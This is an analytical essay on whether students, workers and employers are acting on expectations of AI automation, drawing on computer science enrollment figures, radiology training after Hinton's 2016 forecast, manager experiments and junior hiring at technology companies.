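The clearest change in actual choices is in computer science. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from US colleges, reported these changes between fall 2025 and fall 2026:

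| Students | Change in enrollment |
|---|---|
| Computer science, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
| Computer science, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
| Computer science, graduate programs | −10.4% |
| Health subjects, four-year colleges | +6.2% |

These figures are preliminary and cover 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). But they continue a decline that began the year before. Undergraduate programs have lost 18.4% of their students over two years, and graduate programs 27.1%, according to Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*.

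The graduate figure is weaker evidence of what students expect from AI, because many graduate students come from abroad. New foreign enrollment in all subjects fell 17% in fall 2025, and the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* lists visa problems among the likely causes of the decline in master's students.

Some undergraduates have also moved to neighboring subjects rather than leaving computing. In the Association's 2025 survey, the number of new bachelor's students in computer science fell by 12.9%, but the number across all computing subjects rose by 1.2%. Nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics by fall 2025. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, students considered software engineering and web development risky and AI research safer. These students expect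 AI to change which computing jobs are worth having, a much weaker belief than expecting it to do all of them.

Surveys suggest more switching than the enrollment figures do. In a poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42% of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their major because of AI, and 16% of students said they had changed it. The share who had changed was 21% among men and 12% among women, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). Some students who switch because of AI want to avoid it and others want to work with it, so their moves partly cancel out in the enrollment totals. Some may also have switched for several reasons and named the one the survey asked about.

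Even a student who wants to avoid AI may not choose a subject an economist would call safe. Gecker and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing*, describe Josephine Timperman, who left business analytics for marketing to "AI-proof" her career. An observer who counted both subjects as business degrees would miss her decision.

Two analyses of the same Clearinghouse data disagree about whether students are avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general. Goldman Sachs analysts rated more than 180 majors by how likely AI was to displace workers in the jobs that each major's recent graduates hold. They found no relationship between this risk and enrollment before the 2024–25 academic year, but in 2025–26 enrollment weakened in the riskier majors. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, sorted degrees into five groups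 by exposure and found that enrollment in the most exposed group was 8% higher than in 2017.

Much of the disagreement is about engineering. Goldman rates it as fairly safe, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag put it among the most exposed degrees, so the first analysis counts its growth as a move away from AI exposure and the second counts it as a move toward it. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that more exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly between 2024 and 2025, but the trend was just short of statistical significance. Outside computer science, the evidence that students are avoiding AI-exposed degrees is weak.

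Data on retraining are even harder to interpret. Enrollment in short certificate programs at community colleges rose 28.3% between fall 2021 and fall 2025, according to *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work* (Fernando, 2026). This growth started before ChatGPT, and certificates are cheaper and quicker than degrees, so it would be a mistake to attribute much of it to fear of automation.

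### Separating AI from a weak job market

Students could be leaving computer science because they expect AI to write software in ten years or because recent graduates are struggling to find work now. In 2024 the unemployment rate was 7% for recent computer science graduates and 7.8% for recent computer engineering graduates, roughly three points above the overall rate. Students have reacted to bad job markets before. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* notes that enrollment also fell in the late 1980s and after the dot-com crash, and later recovered.

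AI may not have caused much of the weak job market either. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) concluded, as their title puts it, that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen among young people both with and without degrees, and concluded from this that AI was probably not responsible. The pattern suggests this but doesn't prove it, since unemployment could have risen in the two groups for different reasons.

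According to Goldman analysts' text reprinted in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (2026), enrollment fell by just over 1% on average in majors with both high AI risk and weak recent job growth, and rose by about 3% in majors with low risk and strong job growth. Because the groups differ in both AI risk and job growth, comparing them can't show whether students are responding to forecasts of automation or to the current job market. A better test is whether students are leaving high-risk majors whose graduates still find jobs easily. If they are, they are probably acting on a forecast. If students leave only after jobs disappear, enrollment data will reflect automation later than employment data do.

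The speed of the change is weak evidence that students are acting on a forecast. Goldman's analysts say that students have historically taken a few years to respond to the job market, and suggest that publicity about AI may have made them respond faster this time. I think students now expect programming to be a worse career than they did in 2022, partly because of AI, but the enrollment data don't show when they expect automation to happen.

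### Radiology after 2016

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The advice would have been good if he had been right about both the technology and the jobs, because American radiologists spend about nine years or more in medical school and specialist training. A student who started in 2016 would have finished just as the work disappeared.

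Many medical students have said that AI made radiology less attractive to them. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian students for a paper published in 2019, and 68% agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists, although only 29% thought it would replace them. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. In a British survey of 484 students that Sit and colleagues published in 2020, 49% said AI had made them less likely to consider the field.

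American hospitals kept training radiologists anyway. The writer Deena Mousa reported in 2025 that US programs had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year and that vacancies for qualified radiologists were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation.

The students' answers can be accurate even though the training programs are full. Suppose 1,500 students want 1,200 places, and one in six of them decides against radiology because of AI. That leaves 1,250 applicants, still enough to fill every place, so the number of new radiologists wouldn't show whether Hinton's warning had changed anyone's mind. For radiology and any other course that turns people away, the number of applications is a better measure of what students believe.

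Hinton's forecast was about reading images, which is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals that found radiologists spent just 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may still be right about the direction. A student who chose radiology in 2016 despite his forecast has had good job prospects so far, but she may need the career to last until the 2050s.

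### People who changed careers because they expect AI soon

A few people have made career sacrifices that they attribute to their expectations about AI. The forum member who came to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner than before also began moving into a career in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

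Kokotajlo's choice is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it mostly reflects his distrust of how OpenAI would behave once it had very powerful AI. He could have made the same choice whether he expected such AI in three years or ten. Changing careers to work on AI is also attractive because the field pays well and many people find it exciting. As with the savers on the forums, nobody has counted the people who share these beliefs but stayed in their old jobs.

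### Managers' plans

Managers decide both whether to use AI and whom to hire. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,000 managers in the US and the UK that tested whether those who believe AI can replace workers buy more of it. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, which covered AI's effect on productivity, its potential to displace workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

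Managers who had watched the video about displacement scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than the neutral group on planned AI adoption and on willingness to promote AI at work, so about two in three of them scored below that group's average. They also planned to employ slightly fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, mainly because of the Americans' answers. The video about productivity made no significant difference on average, perhaps because most of the managers already thought well of AI.

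If managers act on these plans, slow adoption could mean that they believe AI can replace their staff and don't want it to, though an outsider would probably conclude that they doubt the technology. However, the experiment measured managers' intentions minutes after they watched a video, and they may feel differently when a competitor cuts its costs.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment in the German tax advice industry, compared employers' estimates of the automatable share of various jobs with expert assessments. Employers who saw the assessments raised their estimates but left their short-term hiring plans unchanged. This would be reasonable for employers who expected the change to take years, since the assessments measured feasibility rather than adoption.

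### Junior hiring at technology companies

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Entrepreneur's *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies* reports. Two months earlier he had predicted that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year, but he had also said that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. His forecast about code therefore didn't imply that Anthropic would need no engineers, though critics sometimes treat the company's continued hiring as proof that it doesn't believe its own forecasts.

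Large technology companies have cut junior hiring much more than other hiring. They still want engineers, but mainly experienced ones. According to CIO Dive's account of an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, a dozen of these companies hired 65% fewer people with less than a year of experience than in 2019, while their total hiring fell by 25%. Channel Partners Conference reports that software engineers now make up 55% of all hires, up from 46%. If these figures cover the same companies, engineering hires fell by only about 10%, from 46% of the old total to 41% (0.75 × 55%).

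LEAP's panel forecast the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have up to one year of experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and about 7% when the survey ran in late 2025. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7%, reaching 7.8% by 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

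The junior share of hiring can be misleading because it also depends on how many experienced people companies hire. The share was 15% in 2023 as well, which Semafor's *Tech companies are hiring fewer early career workers, report says* (2025) describes as an odd year when companies laid off senior staff and had more openings for graduates. The LEAP forecast would be correct whether the companies doubled or halved their hiring of both juniors and others. Some forecasters gave AI as a reason for their low numbers, but others pointed to the wider economy. Orosz (2025) reported in November that more technology companies were hiring junior engineers again.

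### Why a company may expect automation and keep hiring

A company may fill a job today even if it doesn't believe the job will exist in ten years. Suppose an experienced engineer costs $300,000 a year, does work worth $500,000 a year, and costs $100,000 to recruit. The company recovers the recruitment cost in six months, so hiring her shows only that the company expects to need her for at least that long.

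A company takes longer to recoup the cost of hiring a graduate. Suppose he costs $50,000 to recruit and $150,000 a year to employ. His work is worth $100,000 in the first year, while he is learning, and $250,000 a year after that. The company is $100,000 behind after one year and breaks even after two. If it expects AI to take over both jobs in 18 months, it should hire the engineer and turn down the graduate.

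When companies start to expect automation, junior hiring should fall first, so it is better evidence of their beliefs than total hiring. But a company would also cut junior hiring if it expected a recession, or expected its graduates to leave for a competitor once they had learned the job.

Automation can also increase the number of people a company needs. If AI lets each engineer produce twice as much software, and customers buy three times as much because the price falls, the company needs 50% more engineers. If customers buy only 50% more software, it needs 25% fewer. Two companies with the same expectations about AI could therefore have opposite hiring plans because they expect customers to buy different amounts.
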